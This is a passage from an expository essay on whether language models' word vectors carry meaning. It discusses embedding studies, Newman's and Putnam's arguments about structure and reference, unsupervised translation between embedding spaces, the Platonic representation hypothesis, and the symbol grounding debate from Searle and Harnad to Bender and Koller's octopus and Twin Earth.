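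Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied how this structure develops across 339 saved stages from the training of two models, with 12 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each stage they compared the distances between word vectors with people's ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories such as parts of speech. Most of the correlations had peaked or levelled off after about 15% of training.

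At the end of training, distances in the larger model's table correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, for pairs like "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, for pairs like "car" and "road". For GloVe's static vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. In Saussure's terms, "car" and "truck" are paradigmatically related, while "car" and "road" are syntagmatically related. The difference may arise because a static embedding has to store both kinds of relation in one set of vectors, while a language model can represent syntagmatic relations in its later layers, which combine the words in a particular text.

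The table reflects the random values it started with as well as relations between words. Papadimitriou and Prince found that among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of those values. For less common words, the final arrangement still partly matched the random one, presumably because they appeared too rarely in training for the model to erase it. The vectors also kept moving after the first 15% of training, and some of the largest later changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals.

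In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) repeated Osgood's experiment on the input tables of language models. Their human data came from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They analyzed 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the results to get a direction. A word's score was the cosine between its vector and that direction.

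In three Gemma models, these scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good, like Osgood's evaluation, and the third resembled activity. The second matched Osgood's potency less well, with words like "plain" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other.

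These correlations show that the table contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vectors and asked the model questions about the words. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". Across pairs of scales, this kind of side effect was larger when the two directions had a higher cosine, which would not happen if the vectors were arbitrary labels. The effect reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. A word's position in the input table therefore affects how the model describes it, even after all the layers have revised its vector.

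### Whether a word has a meaning of its own

If a model computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word, it is unclear what "the meaning of the word" refers to. The traditional answer is that a word has a list of senses and the context selects one. This works well for "bank", whose senses are unrelated, but less well for polysemy, in which one word has several related senses. For example, "book" can refer to a physical object or a story. People keep finding new uses for such words, so the list would never be complete. Context also does not always select a single sense. Grindrod discusses a sentence in which inspectors have reprimanded a school that was built on an ancient church, where "school" refers to both an institution and a building.

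Some theorists conclude that each word has one core meaning, which the context then modifies. This explains how people can understand a word in a sentence unlike any they have seen or heard, and why they can say something about its meaning when it stands alone. But it is hard to decide what belongs to the core. What all uses of "book" have in common may be too little to count as a meaning, and a core that includes everything any use might need is hard to separate from general knowledge about books.

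Others deny that words have a core meaning. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued that people have no mental dictionary, and that a word's effect depends on the state of the whole network when the word arrives. According to the philosopher Agustín Rayo, each word comes with a "grab-bag" of memories, images and facts, from which people take what they need on each occasion.

Grindrod argues that transformers combine the two views. The input vector acts as the core, and the contextual vectors spread over a region, with no fixed limit on their number. In his view, the input vectors are more than raw material for meanings. They have the same format as the contextual vectors and sensible neighbours, and in one experiment researchers replaced a transformer's input table with word2vec vectors without making it less accurate at classifying documents. His argument assumes that the contextual vectors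 represent meanings, or at least that a transformer is a useful model of a system that interprets language.

The experiment with "winter" supports Grindrod, since it shows that the stored vector influences later judgements about the word. But something can share a format with a meaning without being one. The input vector for "bank" lies between two senses, at a point that no speaker would intend. Grindrod acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, because the model treats unrelated senses in a way that seems plausible only for related ones.

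There is also evidence that the word's form is part of what stays constant. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared activity inside nine models on sentences containing 407 ambiguous words. Two sentences that used the same word in different senses produced more similar activity than two sentences that used different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. In GPT-2, this advantage of form over meaning shrank by more than half between the first layer and the last but never disappeared. Some of the overlap may still come from meaning, because many senses of the same English word are metaphorically related, even when a dictionary database classifies them as far apart.

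In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify the original token from its vector at each layer. This was easiest in the early layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again in the later layers. A model needs to retain information about which word was in the input, at least so that it can repeat the word with the correct spelling. A trace of the original token that lasts through all the layers is therefore weak evidence for a core meaning.

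The stored vector also affects the model's output only through the weights applied to it. In principle, an engineer could rotate every vector in the model and adjust the weights to compensate, and the model would produce the same text. The model's knowledge of "bank" is better described as a function that takes a context and returns a vector. This function depends on the word's row in the input table and on the attention matrices and other weights, which all words share. Defenders of a core meaning can cite the row, and their opponents the range of resulting vectors, but neither alone determines how the model uses the word.

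A relational theory of meaning can accommodate all this, but it has to specify which items are related. For Saussure, a sign joins a sound to a concept, so the two kinds of "bank" are two signs that share a sound. The input table has one row per spelling, so it gives both signs the same position. Contextual vectors separate the two signs, but each vector belongs to a single occurrence of a word, whereas Saussure's values belong to signs in the language as a whole.

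One solution is to treat a cluster of similar occurrences as a sign. Grindrod cites a 2020 study by Sathvik Nair and others, who averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and measured the distances between the averages. Senses that people judged to be unrelated tended to be farther apart than related ones. For "bank", this method would probably give two signs. For "book", whose senses are closely related and may both apply in one sentence, the number of signs is much less clear.

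## Whether relations alone can settle what words mean

If a word's meaning consists only of its relations to other words, a complete record of those relations should be enough to work out what each word means. The two family trees in Hinton's experiment show how such a record can fail to settle this.

### Exchanging the two families

Because the English and Italian trees match in shape, Christopher corresponds to Roberto, Victoria to Lucia and Colin to Alfonso. Take the full list of 112 facts about the two families and replace every name with the counterpart's name:

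| Original fact | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| Colin has-mother Victoria | Alfonso has-mother Lucia |
| Alfonso has-mother Lucia | Colin has-mother Victoria |
| Victoria has-father Christopher | Lucia has-father Roberto |
| Lucia has-father Roberto | Victoria has-father Christopher |

Every fact in the second column was already on the list, so the exchange changes only the order of the facts.

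Suppose a stranger who knows both families receives the list with the names replaced by the codes S1 to S24, but with "mother", "aunt" and the other relation words left in plain English. Each person has a unique place in their own tree. Christopher, for example, is the only English grandfather whose daughter has children. The codes can therefore be matched to people in exactly two ways, and nothing on the list favours either. The stranger can work out the other 23 codes if someone points at Colin and says that he is S7, but that fact connects a code with a person rather than with other codes.

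If an engineer swaps the labels in the same way on the input and output units of a network that has learned all 112 facts, all its answers are still correct. One unit in Hinton's network separated the English from the Italians, but nothing inside the network determined which group was English.

The stranger also had help, because the relation words were not in code. If they are, a further exchange becomes possible. Swap "father" with "mother", "uncle" with "aunt" and so on, and swap these people:

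- Colin and Charlotte
- James and Victoria
- Arthur and Jennifer
- Charles and Margaret
- Christopher and Christine
- Andrew and Penelope

After the swaps, "Colin has-mother Victoria" becomes "Charlotte has-father James", which is also on the list. The corresponding swaps also work for the Italians, so the stranger can no longer tell the men from the women.

More facts might prevent this exchange. If the list also records that Colin lives in Leeds and Alfonso in Turin, exchanging the families works only if "Leeds" and "Turin" are exchanged too, and whether they can be depends on what else the list contains about the two cities. A relational theorist can hope that a whole language contains enough facts to rule out every such exchange.

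### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found a more general problem, which adding more facts does not solve. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) replied to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one, so that two members of the first stand in relation R exactly when their partners stand in relation S. Newman's example is a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone does not resemble being joined by a line.

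Newman objected that if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing except how many things the world contains. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. Suppose that in a group of four, Ann knows only Bob, Bob knows only Cat, Cat knows only Dan, and Dan knows only Ann. We can find the same structure in a teapot, Peru, the number 7 and last Tuesday by defining a relation that holds between the teapot and Peru, Peru and 7, 7 and Tuesday, Tuesday and the teapot, and no other pairs.

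The coded list of family facts has the same problem. We can assign the codes for the people to any 24 teaspoons and let each coded relation word, such as the one for "has-mother", apply to whichever pairs of spoons the list requires. All 112 facts are then true of the spoons, whichever of the 24! (about 6 × 10²³) possible assignments we choose.

The same argument applies to the cosines in an embedding. For any 50,000 objects, some rule assigns exactly those numbers to pairs of them. The claim that an embedding has the same structure as the world is therefore nearly empty until somebody specifies which relation among things the cosines should match. In Stine and Deitrick's definition of meaning for computer models, the analyst must choose a measure of distance, and the structure is always relative to that choice. The choice makes statements about structure informative, but it is not itself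 part of the structure.

Russell could reply that the relation is causal. Newman answered that if we know only structure, "causal" is just a name for whatever relation has that structure, and if we know anything more about causation, we know something besides structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter. Philosophers of science still discuss Newman's objection because it threatens structural realism, the view that successful theories get the structure of the unobservable world right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) notes that many realists and antirealists consider structural realism the most defensible form of scientific realism.

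### Putnam's permutations

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that reference remains open even if we know which sentences are true. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, such as "barks". The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the interpretation we think is correct, and any rule that replaces each object with another, one for one.
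2. Let each name refer to the replacement for its old referent.
3. Let each predicate apply to the replacements for the things it used to apply to.
4. Every sentence is still true if it was true before and false if it was false before, because the names and predicates have changed together.
5. The truth of sentences therefore does not determine what words refer to.

For example, let the rule replace Rex the dog with Tibbles the cat, Tibbles with the Moon, and the Moon with Rex.

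| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tibbles |
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | Rex |
| "barks" | applies to Rex | applies to Tibbles |
| "orbits the Earth" | applies to the Moon | applies to Rex |

"Rex barks" is true under both interpretations, and "Tibbles barks" is false under both. Putnam showed that the same method works for possible situations as well as the actual one, so even knowing exactly when each sentence would be true does not settle what its words refer to.

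Putnam's argument does not require two trees of the same shape, as the exchange of families did, because it reinterprets the predicates along with the names. Adding facts about Leeds and Turin makes no difference, since every new true sentence also stays true under the reinterpretation.

Putnam had earlier defended a more realist view of reference. *Einleitung* (2025), a German introduction to his essays, reports his principle that speakers can refer to things they describe somewhat inaccurately. It also notes that he began to modify his realism in the 1970s, when Michael Dummett was influencing him, and that some followers of his early work regard him as a renegade.

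### Limiting which relations count

The usual reply to Newman and Putnam is that not every set of objects or pairs can be what a word means. In a larger example, the new interpretation of "barks" would apply to an arbitrary mixture of animals, planets and numbers. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some groupings are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural things that fit what speakers say. Another version appeals to causes. Rex, unlike Tibbles, has usually helped cause people to say "Rex". Putnam and Saul Kripke developed this causal approach, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) applies it to language models.

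Putnam dismissed such replies as "just more theory". A permutation can also keep the sentence "Words refer to what causes people to use them" true, by reinterpreting "refer" and "causes". Lewis answered that an interpretation must satisfy the causal restriction itself, not just make a sentence about it true. If Rex causes people to say "Rex", he does so however anyone reinterprets the word "causes".

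Lewis seems to be right about this, but the answer does not help a purely relational theory. Naturalness is a property of things or groups of things, and a causal link connects a word to a thing, so anyone who relies on either accepts that relations among words do not fix reference by themselves. A broader theory can still count relations to the world as part of meaning, as Harman's did when it included perception and action.

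A relational theorist could instead deny that reference is part of meaning. Saussure did not count actual things as part of a sign, so neither Newman nor Putnam directly refutes him. But if meaning is only a position in a system, "Colin" and "Alfonso" have the same meaning in the family list, because the exchange maps each position onto the other. Meaning alone would then not determine which boy a sentence is about.

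### Whether two speakers can mean the same thing

A purely relational theory also makes it hard to explain how two people can share a meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore developed this objection in *Holism* (1992). If only some of a word's relations fix its meaning, there must be a principled way to separate "bachelors are unmarried", which belongs to the meaning, from "bachelors are untidy", which is just a belief. Many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is one. But if every relation counts, any difference in belief is a difference in meaning. If Ann thinks foxes eat berries and Ben doesn't, they mean different things by "fox", so they are not disagreeing. Ann also couldn't change her mind about foxes without changing what she means by "fox".

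Paul Churchland replied that people need only similar meanings, not identical ones. He treated concepts as points in a space, so two people's concepts are similar if they have similar positions. Fodor and Lepore objected that this requires the two spaces to have the same dimensions, and that deciding whether a dimension in Ann's head is the same as one in Ben's brings back the original problem. Churchland later proposed comparing distances within each space, which does not require matching the dimensions.

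Take these invented vectors:

| | fox | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Ben | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 7) | (1, 9, 1) |

The distances from fox to dog, fox to car and dog to car are 3, 4 and 5 for Ann and 6, 8 and 10 for Ben. The three words form a triangle of the same shape for both, although Ben uses three numbers for each word and Ann uses two. If Ben learns something that moves "fox" to (1, 2, 1), his distances become 6.1, 7 and 10, and the two triangles still have roughly the same shape.

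Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tested this method in 2000 on small neural networks that sorted colours into categories. They gave different networks the same colours in different numerical codes, and also varied the number of units in the middle layer. They then calculated the distances between each network's activity patterns for different colours and compared these distances across networks. The distances were often highly correlated, even between networks that received different codes. This supports Churchland's claim that researchers can measure similarity of structure without matching the dimensions.

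However, Laakso and Cottrell knew which patterns to compare because the same colour had produced them. The example of Ann and Ben likewise pairs the vectors they have for the same word. In each case the pairing comes from outside the two spaces. A purely relational theory can meet the objection only if the arrangements themselves determine which points correspond.

### When an arrangement has only one match

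Suppose Ben's three points are labelled only X, Y and Z. The distances are 8 from X to Y, 6 from Y to Z and 10 from X to Z. Halving them gives 4, 3 and 5. Ann's "fox" is 3 from "dog" and 4 from "car". Only Y has those two distances, so Y must be Ben's "fox", Z his "dog" and X his "car". If all three distances were equal, all six ways of matching the points would fit equally well. The four seasons, which earlier formed a square, can be matched to another such square in eight ways.

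Real vocabularies are much less regular than a square. Ten thousand words have about 50 million distances between them, and a wrong matching would have to reproduce nearly all of these to fit as well as the right one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several studies that support this idea. In one of them, Brett Roads and Bradley Love compared concepts in text with the same concepts in images and sounds, and found that the right matching became easier to identify as the number of concepts grew.

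Vocabularies have partial symmetries. Cowley and colleagues, for example, found that water words and temperatures have matching arrangements. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" had corresponding places, though they differ in meaning and shared none of their 20 strongest features. But the match was approximate and covered only a small part of the vocabulary, so a word's relations to the rest of the language can still distinguish it from its counterpart. Here, the two phrases might differ in how they relate to "kettle".

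### Translation without a dictionary

Researchers have used this irregularity to translate words between languages without any known pairs. Guillaume Lample and colleagues started from word vectors trained separately on text in each language. Their method, as Ramidi and Scharp describe it, has two main stages:

1. One network transforms the vectors of, say, English words. A second tries to tell the transformed vectors from Italian ones. The first adjusts its transformation until the second can no longer tell them apart.
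2. The program pairs words that now lie close together, treats the pairs as a provisional dictionary, and calculates the rotation that fits them best.

If the columns of X are the English vectors in these pairs and the columns of Y are their Italian partners, the best rotation (possibly with a reflection) is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. The researchers also corrected for "hubs", words that are close to many others by chance. For English–Italian and English–Spanish, the translations were at least as good as those from methods that start with a dictionary.

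Mikel Artetxe and colleagues replaced the first stage with a method closer to the triangle example. For each word, they listed its similarities to all other words in its own language, sorted these values by size, and looked for words in the other language with similar lists. This worked even for English and Finnish, which are unrelated.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for whole texts and different embedding models. They trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, with no text in common. They trained it to produce vectors that were hard to distinguish from the second model's own, kept their similarities to each other, and returned to their starting points when translated back.

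They tested the translator by giving it a vector from the first model and checking whether the output was closer to the second model's vector for the same text than to any of the second model's vectors for 8,191 other texts. The table shows how often it was.

| Models | Before translation | After translation | After translation, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
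| GTE to Granite | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella both build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors already matched before translation. The other rows are better evidence, because none of their vectors matched before translation. The medical records were harder, perhaps because the translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia-based answers, and because hospital notes resemble each other more closely. Even 9% is far above chance, about 0.01%.

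Newman's objection doesn't make these results trivial, because the methods use similarities between vectors that each model had already fixed, not just any relation that would give the second set of vectors the right structure. The matching could have failed, so the results are good evidence that relations can determine which vector in one space corresponds to which in another, at least when both models have learned from similar text.

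### Whether models converge

The embedding spaces of different models may match because the models are all learning the same thing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola conjecture that as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and text are two projections of one world, like the shadows in Plato's cave.

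Ramidi and Scharp explain the mathematical argument that image models and text models can learn the same structure. If every event had exactly one image and exactly one description, any two events would occur together equally often in both media, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be the same. If an image model and a text model then learned vectors whose dot products equal the PMI, their spaces could differ only by a rotation or reflection. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing does not record observations, and few captions describe everything in a picture.

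The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the researchers used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on some measures of similarity by chance. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity, and deeper models have more layers from which to choose the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairs of images and captions and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled sets exceed. The corrected score is

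s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the observed score and s_max is the highest possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model scores 0.20 and a large one 0.30, with values of τ of 0.14 and 0.25. If s_max is 1, both corrected scores are about 0.07, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Another measure compares all the similarities in two spaces at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability also fell after the correction, from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

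Even agreement about neighbours depends on how finely researchers compare the models. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With more items available, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

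Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. They found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because it applies to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend did not reverse. They consider it an open question whether whole spaces converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models weakens as the test requires their similarities to match more closely.

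Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched words with groups of images without using any known pairs. With ten categories, they got up to 100% right when they could check every possible matching. In a harder test, also with ten categories, their method classified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Structure alone might match words for broad categories with the right images but have more trouble with breeds of dog.

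### From matching vectors to matching things

Translating between two embedding spaces does not reveal what either is about. A scholar who found that two undeciphered scripts had the same pattern of word use could translate one into the other and still understand neither. If the scholar could already read one script, the translation would make the other readable too, but only because the words of the first already have a meaning.

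Matching words with images relies on more than relations among vectors. A photograph shows a particular dog because light from that dog reached the camera, which is a causal link. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similar structure does not determine what an internal state represents. They use Fodor's problem of a state that dogs usually cause but a horse in poor light sometimes causes. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and be correct both times. The similarities in two models could match completely under either description.

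Two words can also match when neither refers to anything. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have corresponding places near the words for "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. A relational theorist could fairly take this as support, since "dragon" has a meaning and its relations to other words are a plausible source of it. The theory has more difficulty with words that do refer to something.

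Suppose that Alfonso marries and the list of family facts records it. Swapping the two families would now change the list, because Alfonso would have a wife and Colin would not, so the stranger can match every code to exactly one person. The marriage helps the stranger work out whom "Colin" refers to, but the name already referred to Colin before the wedding because somebody had given it to him.

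## The grounding problem and the replies to it

A parent who names a baby "Colin" connects the name to a particular child, which no list of relations among names can do. Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the world in this way. Few words began with anything like a naming ceremony, and a language model has had no direct contact with anyone called Colin, so it is unclear what could ground a model's words, or whether they need grounding to have meanings.

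### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. A computer running the same rules would do only what Searle does. Since he would not understand Chinese, he concluded that the computer wouldn't either.

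Some critics replied that a robot with the same program could understand, because it would be in contact with the things it talked about. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's view that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", since their signals would reach the person in the room as further symbols. Others thought a neural network might do better than a rule book. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes Searle's answer, a "Chinese gym" full of people who each do part of the work. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle thought the gym as a whole wouldn't either.

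The psychologist Stevan Harnad built on Searle's example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), but asked about the symbols instead of the person. He wanted to know how symbols could have meanings that are not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A program's symbols can be interpreted consistently, as the words in a book can, but the words in a book depend on readers for their meaning.

In the first version of Harnad's own example, someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, so each definition leads only to more unknown words. Harnad considered this difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts can draw on their first language and their experience of the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thought the task impossible. He compared a purely symbolic program to this learner.

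The experiments on translation without a dictionary support the first half of this, although they used large amounts of running text instead of definitions. Matching one language with another cannot help a learner who has no first language.

Three invented definitions show how a dictionary goes round in circles:

- rain: water that falls from clouds
- cloud: a mass of water drops in the sky
- water: the liquid that falls as rain

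Someone who has learned "water" by drinking and washing can work out "cloud" and then "rain" from their definitions, if they also know the other words in those definitions. They could not start without knowing at least one of the three. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies this reasoning to whole dictionaries. Nobody could learn every word from definitions alone, but someone who first learns a smaller set of words another way can learn the rest from definitions.

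Harnad proposed that perception supplies the first words:

1. The senses produce copies of the patterns that objects cast on them. Comparing these copies lets a person tell two horses apart.
2. A detector, usually learned, keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else. The name "horse" attaches to the output of this detector.
3. Names combine into descriptions. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

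Harnad did not think the pattern on a person's retina means "horse", any more than the image in a camera does. Even the name "horse" is only a reliable response to horses until the person can combine it with other names to make statements.

### From symbols to vectors

Harnad raised the problem for symbolic programs and expected neural networks to help solve it by learning the detectors in the second step. A language model is a neural network, but its input is token numbers, not patterns from the senses. Its vectors are less arbitrary than symbols, since the vectors for "water" and "ice" are similar, but that similarity is still a relation between representations. Giving Harnad's second learner a Chinese thesaurus as well as the dictionary would not reveal which word meant water.

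Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue for this reason that the problem survives the change from symbols to vectors. They also point out that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Water" and the liquid in a lake |
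| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Water" and remembered splashing |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Water", "ice" and "drink" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they have said | A waiter checks whether "water" means still or sparkling |
| Epistemic | A word and stored knowledge | "Water" and a database entry for its boiling point |

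Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. They say the other four kinds, including Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them came to be about the world. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who said that the link between a horse and the pattern it produces on the retina is causal. Rhee (2026) says in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the final version of their paper separates two senses of sensorimotor grounding, one linking representations to each other and one linking sensors directly to the world.

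Their objection to relational grounding resembles Newman's objection to structure. Countless networks of words would be internally consistent, so something else must explain why ours fits the world. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", which do not refer to things. A model that has learned how these words work in reasoning may have learned their whole meaning.

### The octopus argument

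Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Because the octopus has never seen a coconut, its skill with the word would not help it pick one out from a pile of objects.

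The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (the observable part of language, such as marks or bytes) and something outside language.
2. The text that a model learns from contains only form.
3. Nobody can work out a relation from only one of the two things it relates.

Bender and Koller argue that a model that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. They take this to be mainly the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across.

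Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail at unfamiliar questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they discuss a stronger version of the thought experiment in which the islanders may never notice the change. Good performance doesn't refute this version, because it concerns what the messages mean, not how well they work.

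Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume without showing it that meaning is a relation to something outside language. People understand "justice" although no object corresponds to it, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that.

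The meaning of even an everyday term like "postage stamp" seems to depend more on other concepts than on particular objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a chemical signal that intelligent ants use. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" is connected with "payment". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, and that language models have learned a good deal of it.

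These examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent, and that a word's referent is not its whole meaning, but they don't show that "water" could mean what it does without any link to water. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference cannot determine the concept of a stamp, because nobody has considered every possible stamp. But nobody has considered all the water in the universe either, and "water" might still apply to all of it because it is the same substance as the water people drink.

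Piantadosi and Hill's examples also don't address communicative intent, since a speaker can intend to communicate something about justice. They deal with intent separately, arguing that a model turns internal states into words, and that its words express whatever meaning those states have. This reply works only if conceptual role gives those states meaning.

**Does text contain only form?** Text bears what Coelho Mollo and Millière call an imprint of the world. A tree ring similarly contains only wood, but scientists can use it to estimate past rainfall because rain affected how the tree grew. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the order of the verbs matches the order of the events. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also describe AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes and often arranges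 a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its data never included one.

The premise is therefore true of the text itself but misleading about what a learner could get from it. The analogies do not show how much a learner could get, because an astronomer starts out knowing that the measurements are positions of the moon, while the octopus starts without any such knowledge. The premise also no longer describes many current models, which learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers as well as from text.

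Putnam's permutations support Bender and Koller's claim that a learner cannot work out from form alone what words refer to, since they show that even knowing which sentences are true does not settle reference. So the octopus cannot work out from the messages alone which things are coconuts. Its word "coconut" might still refer to coconuts, because people refer to many things that they could not pick out.

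### "Water" on Twin Earth

Putnam gave his best-known example of this in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants, who speak English, call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have said the same things about "water" and had the same experiences of it. Putnam argued that the speaker on Earth was nevertheless talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ.

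On Earth and Twin Earth, all the relations among words are the same, but "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet. If the two planets had produced identical texts, word2vec would learn the same vector for "water" from both, given the same random starting values. The vector therefore cannot by itself determine which liquid the word refers to.

A purely relational theorist can answer, as with "Colin" and "Alfonso", that "water" had the same meaning on both planets and that reference is separate from meaning.

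Piantadosi and Hill take a less extreme position. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's conceptual role, which matters for some words and not others. They would presumably say the two speakers shared most of the meaning of "water". They describe the discovery that water is H₂O as enriching a concept that already had a meaning. Likewise, they think a model with only one kind of input has some meaning, which other kinds of input could enrich.

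But Piantadosi and Hill define conceptual role by relations among internal states, and no such relation differed between the two Twin Earth speakers in 1750. If reference is part of the meaning of "water", then meaning includes more than conceptual role in their sense, as it does in Ned Block's two-factor theory. Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relationships between concepts lets a person determine what a word refers to. Twin Earth suggests that these relationships are enough only together with facts about where the person lives.

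### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the trees apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argue that a model's inputs, though only strings of text, are strings "with natural histories", and that these histories may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts because the islanders' word does.

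On this view, the right patterns of co-occurrence can be enough if they have the right causes. Suppose a machine printing random letters happened to produce an exact copy of Wikipedia. A model trained on the copy could have the same vectors as one trained on the original, but only the second would have got its word "water" from people writing about water.

Rhee reports that Koch (2025) defends a stronger version based on Saul Kripke's work. In Kripke's account, somebody gives a thing a name, others pick up the name from them, and reference passes down the chain. Koch argues that models can join such chains for proper names and some general terms.

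Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Whether language models intend anything is disputed, so a defender of inherited reference must either drop this condition or find something in the model that can replace the intention. Training is one candidate, because it makes the model keep using "water" as people do. But a model could learn the same pattern from the random copy of Wikipedia, so learning it can at most supplement the causal history.

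### Selection for a function

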